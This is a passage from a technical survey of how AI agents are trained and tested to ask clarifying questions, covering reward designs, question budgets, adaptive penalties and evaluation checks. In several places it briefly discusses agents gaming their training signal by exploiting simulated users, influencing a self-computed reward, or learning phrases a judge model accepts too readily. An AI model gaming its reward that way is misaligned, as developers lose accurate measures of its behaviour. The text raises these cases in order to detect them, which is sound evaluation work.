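In practice, a question that adds nothing can score below zero even without a penalty for asking. In the third design, irrelevant exchanges often lowered the probability that the model gave to the true goal, because the extra text distracted it. This helps explain why the agent asked so few questions. But the deterrent depends on a weakness of the model. The extra text might have no effect on a stronger model, and the question would then score zero.

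For session B, a developer could combine information gain with a small penalty for every question. The gain shows which questions are useful, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop when there is nothing left to learn.

### What the reward needs to know

All of these designs use information during training that the agent won't have afterward. AskBench, IntentRL and DialogGRPO need a list of hidden facts or preferences. The other two need the user's true goal or the correct answer, and CIGAsk also needs a label for ambiguity. Records of real conversations rarely contain any of this, so the agent trains with a simulated user that is given the information, and it can learn to exploit patterns in the simulated user's replies.

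The most obvious problem is a simulated user who is too helpful. If the user recites the whole instruction when asked, "Could you tell me more?", that vague question earns the maximum gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes this problem and uses a strict simulated user, who reveals a detail only in reply to a specific and relevant question. Real people, however, often volunteer several details at once. When Sun and colleagues tested Nous with ten people, it needed 17.3 turns on average, compared with 20.3 with the simulated user. An agent trained with a strict user may therefore ask several narrow questions when one open question would do.

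An agent can also influence the measurement if the reward is computed from its own probabilities. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing CIGAsk's frozen copy with the model in training. The answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the agent asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%. Auzina and colleagues let the model score itself and still got good results, so the practice doesn't always fail. But a frozen copy is easy to keep, and it prevents the agent from influencing the measurement in this way.

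For the comparison, CIGAsk deletes only the user's reply and keeps the agent's question. If it deleted both, an agent could earn credit by putting a guess in its question. For example, "Do you want the evening nonstop on the 9th?" contains the words of a possible goal, so it might make that goal more probable even if the user's reply is unclear.

Language models that judge the quality of questions did badly in two of these studies. In the τ-bench experiment, training on a judge's ratings lowered airline success to 8.0%, below the 14.3% without any questions. When Luo and colleagues replaced the embedding model's match score with a language model's judgment, only 3.6% of the agent's questions matched a hidden preference. This comparison may favour the original version, because their simulated user also uses embeddings to decide which questions are relevant. However, the score of the final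 reports fell too, from 43.65 to 39.65.

IntentRL uses embeddings to treat a question as a repeat if its wording is close enough to something earlier in the conversation, but this can penalize questions the agent needs to ask. "Which day do you want to fly out?" and "Which day do you want to fly back?" are almost identical, but a traveller booking a return trip has to answer both. An agent might also avoid the penalty by rewording a question it has already asked.

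AskBench gives its judge the narrower job of deciding whether a message asks about a particular fact on the list. This is easier to check than a general rating, and the trained agent improved. But the same judge scored the questions in training and in the main test, so if the agent learned phrases that this judge accepts too readily, its coverage would look better than it is. The researchers used other models to check the judgments of final answers, but they didn't fully check the judgments about questions, which supply most of the turn-level reward.

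## Setting a question budget and adjusting it

A question budget limits how many questions an agent may ask in a session. To set one, a developer needs only a number and a program that counts. Rewards for single questions require much more, such as the user's true goal or a list of missing facts. Developers can limit questions in three ways:

- With a hard cap, a program outside the agent counts its questions and refuses any beyond the limit.
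- With a request in the prompt, the agent's instructions tell it to ask sparingly, but nothing stops it from asking more.
- With a dynamic budget, the limit changes with the task, the user or the progress of training.

In the flight example, a hard cap of three questions leaves session A unchanged and prevents the two repeated questions in session B. A cap of two would make the agent in session A guess between the last two flights, which would lower its average reward from 1 to 0.5. A cap also doesn't prevent the agent from wasting questions within its budget, for example by asking for the date twice.

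### Which messages count toward the cap

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of hard caps. It tested eight language models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.6, without training them. The 382 tasks came from four areas of customer service: the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product. The simulated user stated a goal in one short sentence and gave further details only when the agent asked.

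The cap covers only discretionary messages, meaning those that ask for something company policy doesn't require. An agent can always ask for a customer's ID or get approval before cancelling an order. If it adds an optional question to a required one, the whole message counts toward the cap. A language model sorts the messages, and its labels matched those of two human annotators 91.0% of the time on average. The annotators matched each other 90.0% of the time.

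The prompt states the agent's question limit. If the agent tries to exceed it, the program withholds the question from the user and tells the agent to proceed with what it knows. If the agent keeps trying, it gets a fixed reply that the user has no time for more questions.

The cap applies to messages, and one message can contain several questions. Without a cap, agents sent 2.84 discretionary messages per session, containing 5.39 questions. With a cap of one, they sent 0.84 messages containing 1.74 questions. Capped agents asked slightly more questions per message but about two thirds fewer in total.

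### A formula for user-attention cost

Zhang and colleagues' measure of the burden on the user starts at 1 for each discretionary message and adds two surcharges:

cost of a session = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the message is to read and answer, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how valuable the answer should be. Each message therefore uses between 1 and 3 units. A language model gives both scores without seeing the user's reply. It gives a high v only to a question that avoids all four kinds of waste described earlier.

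Suppose every question in the flight example has an r of 18, the three useful questions have a v of 9, and the two repeats have a v of 0. Each useful question then uses 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units, and each repeat uses 1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1. Session A uses 3.6 units in total and session B uses 7.8. B asks 1.7 times as many questions as A but uses 2.2 times as many units.

To test whether the burden scores match people's judgments, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations without knowing the scores. In half the pairs, the two conversations had similar lengths and the same number of discretionary messages, so the message count alone couldn't predict which was more tiring. When the annotators chose one of these as more tiring, they chose the one with the higher burden score 75.0% of the time (95% interval: 64.5% to 84.9%).

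Most of the agreement came from the value score, which matched the annotators 73.6% of the time by itself. The readability score matched them 57.3% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance. However, the pairs differed much more in value than in readability, so the study was a weak test of the readability score.

In the other half of the pairs, the number of messages differed. Annotators found the questions more burdensome in the conversation that had more questions 90.8% of the time, but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions is therefore only part of what makes a conversation tiring.

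This is useful evidence that a repeated or avoidable question is worse than a good one. But, as in RideWay's test, the annotators read transcripts rather than answering the questions themselves, and there were only two of them.

### What budgets of one to three questions achieve

The results, averaged over all models and areas, were:

| Budget | Messages per session | Attention cost saved | Reward, out of 100 | Share of uncapped reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
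| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No cap | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns describe the same results, but the loss from a cap looks much smaller as a share of the reward. Agents with a budget of one question kept 86% of the reward, and agents that asked no optional questions still kept 72%. Asking added 14.0 points, and the one-question budget gave up about half of that gain. A developer who wants to know whether a cap blocks useful questions should therefore look at the last column.

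The savings also depend on what counts as a burden. Under the caps, agents sent about 3.7 policy-required requests per session, which users also had to answer. When Zhang and colleagues added one unit for each of these requests, the savings fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

One question was enough in some areas and far too few in others:

| Area | Messages without a cap | Gain from asking, in points | Gain kept with one question | Gain kept with three |
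| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 3.76 | 21.5 | 35% | 76% |
| Airline | 3.71 | 10.5 | 20% | 65% |
| Telecom | 2.60 | 7.6 | 34% | 76% |
| WebShop | 1.28 | 16.4 | 93% | 96% |

In WebShop, an agent can ask for the size, colour and price limit in one message. A budget of three raised attention cost there by 10%, because mentioning the budget in the prompt encouraged some models to use it. This encouragement helped Llama 4 Maverick, which sent only 0.22 messages per session without a cap. With a budget of three, it sent 0.36 more and its reward rose by 3.3 points.

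### The break-even valuation

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much reward a user would give up to avoid the extra questions. The break-even valuation is

break-even = reward lost / attention cost saved

A budget of three questions lowers the reward by 2.8 points and the cost by 1.58 units, from 4.42 to 2.84, so each unit of cost saved lowers the reward by about 1.8 points. A user who would give up more than that to avoid one unit of cost is better off with the cap. This break-even rate is 2.2 points per unit for a budget of one and 1.8 for a budget of two.

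In the same data, raising the budget from zero to one question adds 8.2 points of reward per extra message, raising it from one to two adds 5.1, and each extra message beyond that adds about 3. If a question has to raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points to be worth asking, as in the earlier pricing example, the right budget here is one or two questions.

These values depend heavily on how much the user volunteers. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with the benchmarks' original instructions for the simulated user, and agents needed fewer questions. A budget of one question lowered GPT-6 Astra's reward from 78.3 to 58.3 with the reserved user, but only from 88.3 to 85.8 with the original user. This comparison used 20 tasks in each of three areas, and nobody knows which simulated user is closer to real customers.

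Caps also worked less well in a separate test on research questions, where the simulated user held between 2 and 20 hidden clues. Caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention cost by only 15.6% on average and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

### Asking sparingly in the prompt

The other agents in the customer-service test had no cap, but their prompt described the user's time and attention as costly. It told them to ask only when they couldn't proceed otherwise, and to keep each question brief. The prompt reduced the attention cost by 16% and lowered the reward by 2.4 points. A budget of three questions lowered the reward by about the same amount but reduced the attention cost by more than twice as much.

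The prompt affected some models much more than others. On the shop tasks, it cut GPT-6 Astra's attention cost by 43% but GPT-4.1's by only 5%. A developer can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another, whereas a cap limits every model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, though, because the capped agents also saw a specific number in their prompt, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a stated number without a cap. They also adapted Dong and colleagues' rule of asking only when the benefit exceeds the cost, but their version didn't reduce attention cost.

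### Reviewing each question before it uses the budget

Zhang and colleagues added a memory-guided review to help an agent choose its questions. Before a discretionary question reaches the user, the same language model reads a record of the user's exact replies, a summary of what the tools have returned and the number of questions left. It approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

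At the same budget, the review cut attention cost by a further 12.7% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value score of 4 or below but only 5% of those with a score of 8 or above. Agents with the review earned about the same reward as capped agents with the same attention cost. The review added 1.8 model calls and about 8 seconds per session.

The review was selective mostly because of the memory. Without it, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates, because the model couldn't see answers that had dropped out of its recent context. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra often asked again for a phone number the user had already given. The rate of repeated questions about the phone line was 36% without memory, 18% when the model could read more of the recent conversation, and 1% with the full record of replies.

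In WebShop, however, the review also blocked questions the agent needed to ask. When a product page listed the available waist sizes, the review sometimes treated the shopper's size as known, although the page doesn't show which size the shopper wants. With the same number of questions, agents with the review learned 2.9 percentage points fewer of the shopper's hidden requirements.

A revised version had to give a specific reason for each question it blocked, such as an earlier answer from the user. This raised WebShop reward by 5.2 points for three models. In development tests on the shop tasks, it lowered reward by 9.4 points, with large uncertainty, so Zhang and colleagues used it only for WebShop. The right rule for blocking questions seems to depend on the task.

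### Larger budgets for agents that ask well

Some models gain far more from their questions than others. Without a cap, GPT-6 Astra gained 7.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3, while no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 messages per session and gained 31.9 points compared with asking nothing, while GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 messages and gained 5.5 points.

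It makes sense to give an efficient asker a larger budget, because each extra question is more likely to be worth the user's time. If a user would give up 3 points of reward to avoid one unit of cost, the best budget is three questions for GPT-6 Astra, two for Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. The best budget also depends on the user:

| Points a user would give up to avoid one unit | Best for GPT-6 Astra | Best for GPT-4.1 | Best single budget for all eight |
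| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | No cap | No cap |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 3 points per unit, giving each model its own best budget improved the result by only 0.9 points over giving every model two questions. That gain is probably an overestimate, because Zhang and colleagues chose the budgets and measured the improvement on the same sessions. A developer with one model can try a few budgets and choose from the results, but adjusting the budget very finely is unlikely to be worth the effort.

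### A price that adjusts during training

All of these caps apply to agents that are already trained. Developers can also build a budget into training, as Ramrakhya and colleagues did when they penalized their household robot for each question over its limit. They set the penalty by hand, but a training program can instead adjust it until the agent's average number of questions meets the limit.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* uses this method in InteractCS-RL, a system from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The agent handles complaints about late, damaged or missing food orders and can offer customers vouchers. The penalty applies to costly concessions such as these vouchers, not to questions. The experiment therefore shows whether an adjusting penalty can keep an agent within a limit, but not what happens when the limit is on questions.

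The goal of training is

maximize J_R, subject to J_C ≤ δ

where J_R is the agent's average reward, J_C is its average cost per session and δ is the limit. For Meituan's agent, the limit was a voucher in at most 30% of sessions. For a question budget, J_C would be the average number of questions. The standard way to handle such a limit is to combine both quantities into one:

L = J_R − λ × (J_C − δ)

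The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent learns to maximize L at the current value of λ. Since λ × δ is the same whatever the agent does, this is equivalent to using the additive penalty described earlier, with λ as the penalty per question. The program then raises λ if the average number of questions is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below.

Suppose the target is 2 questions per session, the agent currently averages 3.5, and the price is 0.05. With a gain of 0.02, which sets how strongly the price reacts, the update is

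new price = 0.05 + 0.02 × (3.5 − 2) = 0.08

If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, increasing the penalty per question from 0.05 to 0.08 means that a question has to raise the chance of success by 8 percentage points, instead of 5, to be worth asking. The developer chooses the number of questions, and training adjusts the penalty to match it.

A simple update like this can overshoot. If the agent's average then falls to 2.5, the price still rises, to 0.09, because the average is above the target. The agent may end up asking too little before the price comes down again. InteractCS-RL uses a PID controller, a method engineers use to keep machines at a set temperature or speed. If e is the current average minus the limit, the update is

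new λ = old λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all e so far) + K_D × (change in e since the last step)

The program keeps the result between zero and a maximum. The K_P term is the simple update. The K_I term raises the penalty further when the average stays above the limit for a long time, and the K_D term lowers it when the average is falling. In the example, e falls from 1.5 to 0.5. With a K_D of 0.01 and a K_I of zero, the K_P term adds 0.01 in the second update and the K_D term subtracts 0.01, so the penalty stays at 0.08.

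With the controller, a model with 7 billion parameters gave vouchers in 30.8% of sessions. The rate was 38.8% with no penalty and 34.5% with a simpler adjusting penalty. A fixed penalty cut it to 24.6%, but the simulated customers were less satisfied, averaging 2.52 out of 5 compared with 2.74 under the controller. The comparison included only one fixed penalty, so a lower one might also have come close to 30%.

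Satisfaction was also lower, at 2.60, with no penalty on vouchers. Limiting vouchers can't raise the highest achievable satisfaction, so some of the controller's advantage must come from chance or from how training went. The evidence is clearer that the controller kept the voucher rate near its target.

GRPO could interfere with this method because it removes the effect of the question penalty's size when every run in a group succeeds. A strong agent will often succeed in every run, so the controller's adjustments would have little effect until the penalty reached zero. A developer should therefore use a variant such as Dr. GRPO.

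*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) applies the idea to questions. At each turn, a coding agent either asks the user a question or submits its program. Training maximizes the share of tests the program passes while limiting the expected number of questions per session. It uses PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that doesn't compare groups of runs, so the cancellation in GRPO needn't arise.

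Unlike a hard cap, a limit on the average lets an agent with a target of two questions ask five on a difficult task if it asks fewer on easy ones, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum for any individual user. The penalty for asking applies only during training, so nothing enforces the limit if the users change. Meituan's 7-billion-parameter agent, for example, gave vouchers in 30.8% of sessions with difficult customers and 34.6% with easier ones. A developer could train toward an average and keep a higher hard cap as a safeguard.

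### A cost stated in the prompt

Some users are happy to answer questions, while others want an immediate answer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to serve both. The prompt states two costs, α for each question and β for each word of the final answer, and the reward is

reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words

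Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's team. The agent can guess, answer for both teams or ask which team the user means. The break-even rule applies to words as well as questions here, so the agent should list both answers only if that raises its expected accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, by more than the penalty for the extra words.

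For each question and pair of costs, Berant and colleagues ran many conversations with a simulated user and worked out which sequence of actions earned the most on average. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Using the average matters because a single high-scoring conversation may contain a lucky guess. The model was Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, and they compared it with two of Google's larger Gemini models that received the costs in a prompt but no training:

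| Cost of a question, α | Trained Gemma 2 asked | Gemini 2.5 Flash asked | Gemini 3 Flash asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for each one rose, when it should have asked fewer. The trained model asked fewer, and it also adjusted appropriately to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer without being trained to, so newer models may need less training for this.

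The trained model learned how often to ask at a given α better than it learned which requests to ask about. When α rose from 0 to 20, the best choice changed for only some requests. The model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and 49% of the changes it did make were right. On a second dataset, about financial documents, these figures were 62% and 58%.

Each conversation allowed at most one question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stated penalty can control questioning in a longer session. Two related papers trained agents to follow limits on tool use instead. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives the agent a maximum number of searches. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) covers limits on steps, text and calls to apps, and its agents also coped with limits they hadn't seen in training. When they had few steps,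 they made more calls in each step, much as Zhang and colleagues' agents put more questions into each message.

### Learning when to stop

A budget can also vary with the task, so that the agent stops asking once it knows enough. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide when to stop in medical conversations. One model asks a simulated patient questions, the trained model decides after each reply whether to continue, and a third model gives the diagnosis.

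Simply training on conversations that stopped at a good point didn't work well. The model learned to stop when a conversation was long, whatever the patient had said. Liu and colleagues therefore built pairs of nearly identical conversations:

1. They found a conversation in which the latest question and reply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled it "stop".
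2. They replaced that question and reply with another that left the chance below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
3. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each label.

Both conversations in a pair have the same number of questions, so the model can't tell them apart by length and has to use what the patient said.

The paper compared this result with asking a fixed number of questions equal to the average. This is a good comparison because a stopping rule is worth the trouble only if it does better than a fixed number. CaRT produced more correct diagnoses than the fixed number, while the untrained model and the one trained without pairs did about as well as the fixed number or only slightly better. On skin conditions, which weren't in the training data, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than a fixed number.

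The written explanations had mixed effects. On 102 test conversations, a model trained on the pairs alone made the right choice 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pairs-only model overfit the training examples, since the full method did better in a follow-up test of what the models had learned internally. That test used few conversations, so the evidence for the explanations is weaker than for the pairs.

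Adding reinforcement learning made the conversations longer. The reward was +1 for continuing when the chance of a correct diagnosis was below one half and +1 for stopping when it was above, with no penalty for asking a question. If the chance never reaches one half, the agent gets the most reward by continuing to ask, even when no further question would help. This may be why the conversations grew longer. CaRT also doesn't choose the questions, so it can end a series of poor ones but can't improve them.

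### One long message or several short ones

A cap on messages encourages an agent to ask for everything at once, which works only if the agent already knows what is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with problems that are missing a known number of facts. The agent requests facts from a program, which returns their values, and the researchers check whether it obtained enough to determine the answer.

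On logic and gene regulation problems, agents often got more of what they needed when they spread the same number of requests over more turns. One likely reason is that models are poor at planning all their requests in advance. On logic problems with two missing facts, no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time. Models were also about four times as likely to underestimate the number of missing facts as to overestimate it. An agent that asks for one fact at a time can use each answer to decide what to ask next.

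The order of the questions can matter too. In medical problems, whether a patient's pelvic pain is sudden or long-lasting determines which examination should come next. Agents that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

Mathematics problems were an exception. When agents could request only one quantity per turn, they often stopped too early and guessed, so spreading questions over several turns helps only if the agent keeps asking.

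Huang and colleagues treated every request as equally burdensome, and their agents got the facts from a program that could answer any number of requests. A person may prefer one message with three questions to three separate interruptions. In the flight example, the date, time of day and number of stops don't depend on each other, so an agent can reasonably ask for all three together. If the date would change which other questions matter, the agent should ask for it first, and a cap of one message would be too strict.

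### Which dynamic budgets researchers have tested

| What sets the budget | What researchers have done |
| --- | --- |
| A price that adjusts in training | Tested on vouchers in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*; applied to coding agents' questions in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* |
| A cost stated in the prompt | Tested by Berant and colleagues, with at most one question |
| A limit stated in the prompt and varied in training | Tested on searches and other tool use, but not on questions to users |
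| A learned decision to stop | Tested by Liu and colleagues with simulated patients |
| The smallest number of questions a task needs | Tested by Ramrakhya and colleagues, who knew that number in advance |
| A user's preferences, learned from feedback or behaviour | Proposed by Berant and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, but not tested by either |

Learning how much each user minds being asked questions is untested, but it may be the most useful way to set a budget. In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service test, the best setting for GPT-4.1 changed from no cap to a single question when each unit of user attention saved was worth 3 points instead of 1. Differences between users could therefore matter at least as much as differences between models. Until someone tests a way to learn these preferences, developers can let users choose how often the agent asks.

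## Testing whether the agent asks better or only less

Penalties, turn-level rewards and budgets all tend to reduce the number of questions an agent asks. The agent may have dropped pointless questions or useful ones, and the average count can be the same in both cases. Six tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | Fault it exposes | How the fault shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare agents at equal question counts | The agent asks less but chooses no better | The old agent does equally well under a cap |
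| Report recall beside precision | The agent has stopped asking | High precision, low recall |
| Count the requests in each message | The agent packs several questions into one message | Fewer messages, but as many requests |
| Examine failed sessions separately | The agent gives up on hard tasks, or never stops asking | Very few or very many questions in failed sessions |
| Vary how much the simulated user volunteers | The agent relies on the user to supply facts unasked | Success falls when the user says less |
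| Have people read transcripts | The agent has learned what an automatic judge accepts | People don't prefer its sessions |

### Equal question counts

Suppose the old agent succeeds in 60% of sessions with a cap of one question and 70% with a cap of two, and always asks as many as the cap allows. After training with a penalty, the new agent averages 1.5 questions and succeeds in 65%. The developer could have got the same result without training by applying each cap to half the sessions. If the new agent instead succeeded in 72%, it would be choosing better questions or making better use of the answers.

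The developer shouldn't just pick sessions where each agent happened to ask two questions. Agents ask more on tasks they find hard, so the two agents' sessions may cover different tasks.

Zhang and colleagues put a cap on an agent that chooses questions by estimated information gain. It asked as often as an ordinary agent with the same cap, but a language model rated its questions 8.8 points lower in value, out of 100. When both agents demanded equal attention, it also earned 4.6 fewer points of reward. The team's memory-guided review produced questions that scored 1.8 points higher than those of capped agents that asked equally often, although a judge from another model family found a smaller gain.

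The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it asks them. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models on 38 simulated consultations in which the user reveals important facts gradually. Success had almost no correlation with the number of rounds (0.07) but a strong one with a rating of how targeted and well ordered the questions were (0.87). Stronger models may be better at both asking questions and completing the task, so this doesn't prove that good questions caused the success.

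### Recall beside precision

An agent can get perfect precision by asking a single useful question, so the developer also needs to measure its recall. Recall can be low even without a cap on questions. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, agents that could ask freely obtained only 31.1% of the missing requirements.

How much harm this does depends on how often real users leave something out. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study, analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's chat service Claude.ai. A language model labelled the conversations, and the researchers received only grouped results. It found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. The sources of friction were:

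| Source | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An underspecified request | 18.8% | 9% |
| An underspecified request that the model then misread | 42.0% | 21% |
| The model alone, for example through a false statement | 38.6% | 19% |
| A user with hostile aims | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Friction therefore began with an underspecified request in about 30% of all conversations. This figure is rough, partly because the definition of friction includes underspecification itself, so a vague request could count even if it did little harm. The researchers also checked each kind of label on only ten conversations from another collection, and revised the instructions until the model agreed with them on all ten. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, whose users may write more careful requests. Still, missing information seems common enough that an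 agent shouldn't earn a good score by asking nothing.

### Facts that change the plan and facts that don't

Recall can also rise because an agent asks about everything. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) check for this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request, incomplete or outdated records, and a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a precisely stated problem. A user has the missing facts and can send up to 15 messages.

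In one task, two vehicles take passengers door to door. The records give vehicle 1 until 11:40 to return to the depot, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a fact like this a twin. The full set of tasks contains 131 facts that matter and 95 twins.

To classify the facts, they first define the loss of a plan. The loss is 1 if nobody could carry the plan out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a missing fact is

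regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the records are right, loss if the fact is true)

Regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't ask. A twin has a regret of zero. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities, because it depends only on the worst case.

A fact can change the result without changing the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe stays the same, so the agent has zero regret if it doesn't ask about the price.

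The agent then submits a plan, and may revise it up to twice if the user rejects it. Tang and colleagues ran four models once on every task with a simulated user, and once more with all the facts given at the start:

| Agent | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Loss with all facts given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
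| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The agents were much better at planning than at getting the facts they needed. When they had to ask for missing facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact.

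The three agents that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small difference disappeared in the larger of the two sets built from big planning problems, which has 17 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Counting its questions or the facts it learned would have made it look diligent.

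But the comparison with twins is somewhat harsh. It classifies a question by the fact that turned out to be true, which an agent can't know in advance. Vehicle 2's return time of 10:40 didn't matter, but a much earlier one might have, so asking about it could have been reasonable. The classification also treats all relevant facts equally. Vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows everything else. An ideal agent would therefore learn some twins and miss some relevant facts, though it should probably show a stronger preference for relevant facts than these agents did.

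Scoring only the final plans hides most of the differences in how the agents ask. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once users started rejecting its plans. The other three agents' losses began between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended within 0.03 of each other. To measure how well an agent asks, a developer should score its first proposal separately, before the user corrects it.

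### Several questions in one message

If a penalty or cap applies to messages, an agent can avoid it by asking the same things in fewer messages. "Which date, what time of day and how many stops?" is one message with three requests. A developer should therefore count both messages and requests. If messages fall from three per session to one but requests stay at three, the agent has only combined its questions. Some users may prefer that, but they still have to supply three answers.

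Packing several requests into one message can raise Zhang and colleagues' attention cost only slightly, because asking for a single thing is one of five points in the readability rating. Their memory-guided review passed a check for packing, because most of its reduction in attention cost came from sending 10.9% fewer messages, not from putting more into each one.

A strict simulated user can stop an agent from benefiting from packing several requests into one question. In Ask2Decide, the simulated user doesn't answer "Any other constraints?" and asks the agent to be more specific if a question covers more than three objects. For CIGAsk, Li and colleagues wrote a stricter simulated user, which is told to answer only the one thing the agent asked about, in fewer than 20 words, and to push back if the agent asks for "more details". These rules are useful in training, but they penalize an agent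 for combining three simple questions that most people would happily answer together. When measuring an agent, it is safer to let the simulated user answer and to report the number of requests.

### Failed sessions

An average over all sessions can hide two opposite faults. An additive penalty can lead an agent to ask very few questions in the sessions it fails, while a success-gated score can lead it to ask a great many. Developers should compare agents on the same tasks to find either fault. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also reports how often an agent has to be forced to give its final answer, which helps identify agents that don't stop asking questions on their own.

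Quality ratings that ignore success can reward an agent for giving up. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, scored the quality of dialogues and the success of tasks separately. Each of their 2,620 problems starts with a vague request, such as when the "big game" is, from a user who has the Los Angeles Lakers in mind. Two further requests follow. One language model, GPT-OSS-120B, does all the judging. It rates quality from 0 to 1 on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and decides whether the agent fully met each request. The results for four of the nine agents were:

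| Agent | Overall quality | Efficiency | Requests met | Messages to the user before answering, per dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 0.696 | 56.3% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 0.604 | 69.6% | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.439 | 67.9% | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 0.433 | 57.0% | 3.05 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score of the nine agents and the second-lowest success rate. The two rankings correlated at only 0.23. In one dialogue, a user wanted to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and gave up on all three requests, and the judge rated the dialogue 0.925. The judge gave 0.9 or higher to 63 dialogues in which this agent had failed every request. Each of those dialogues would have scored zero under a success-gated score.

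Gholami and colleagues checked the judge against people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 for success and 0.53 for quality. The success rates are therefore more reliable than the quality scores, but they still contain errors. In one session, a tool gave the wrong Pacific time for a meeting and Opus 4.8 corrected it, but the judge failed the agent because its answer didn't match the tool's.

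Developers should also read some failed sessions to see whether the agent or the simulated user caused the failure. When GPT-4o-mini couldn't find the Lakers' schedule, the simulated user made up a date and an opponent and based its later requests on them. Any extra questions after that point are weak evidence about the agent.

### Users who volunteer less

A talkative simulated user can hide an agent's failure to ask questions. Developers should run the same tasks with at least two versions of the user, one who volunteers details and one who gives them only on request. The choice of user can reverse a conclusion. With GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one question, Zhang and colleagues' review raised reward by 11.7 points with a reserved user but lowered it by 2.5 points with the original user.

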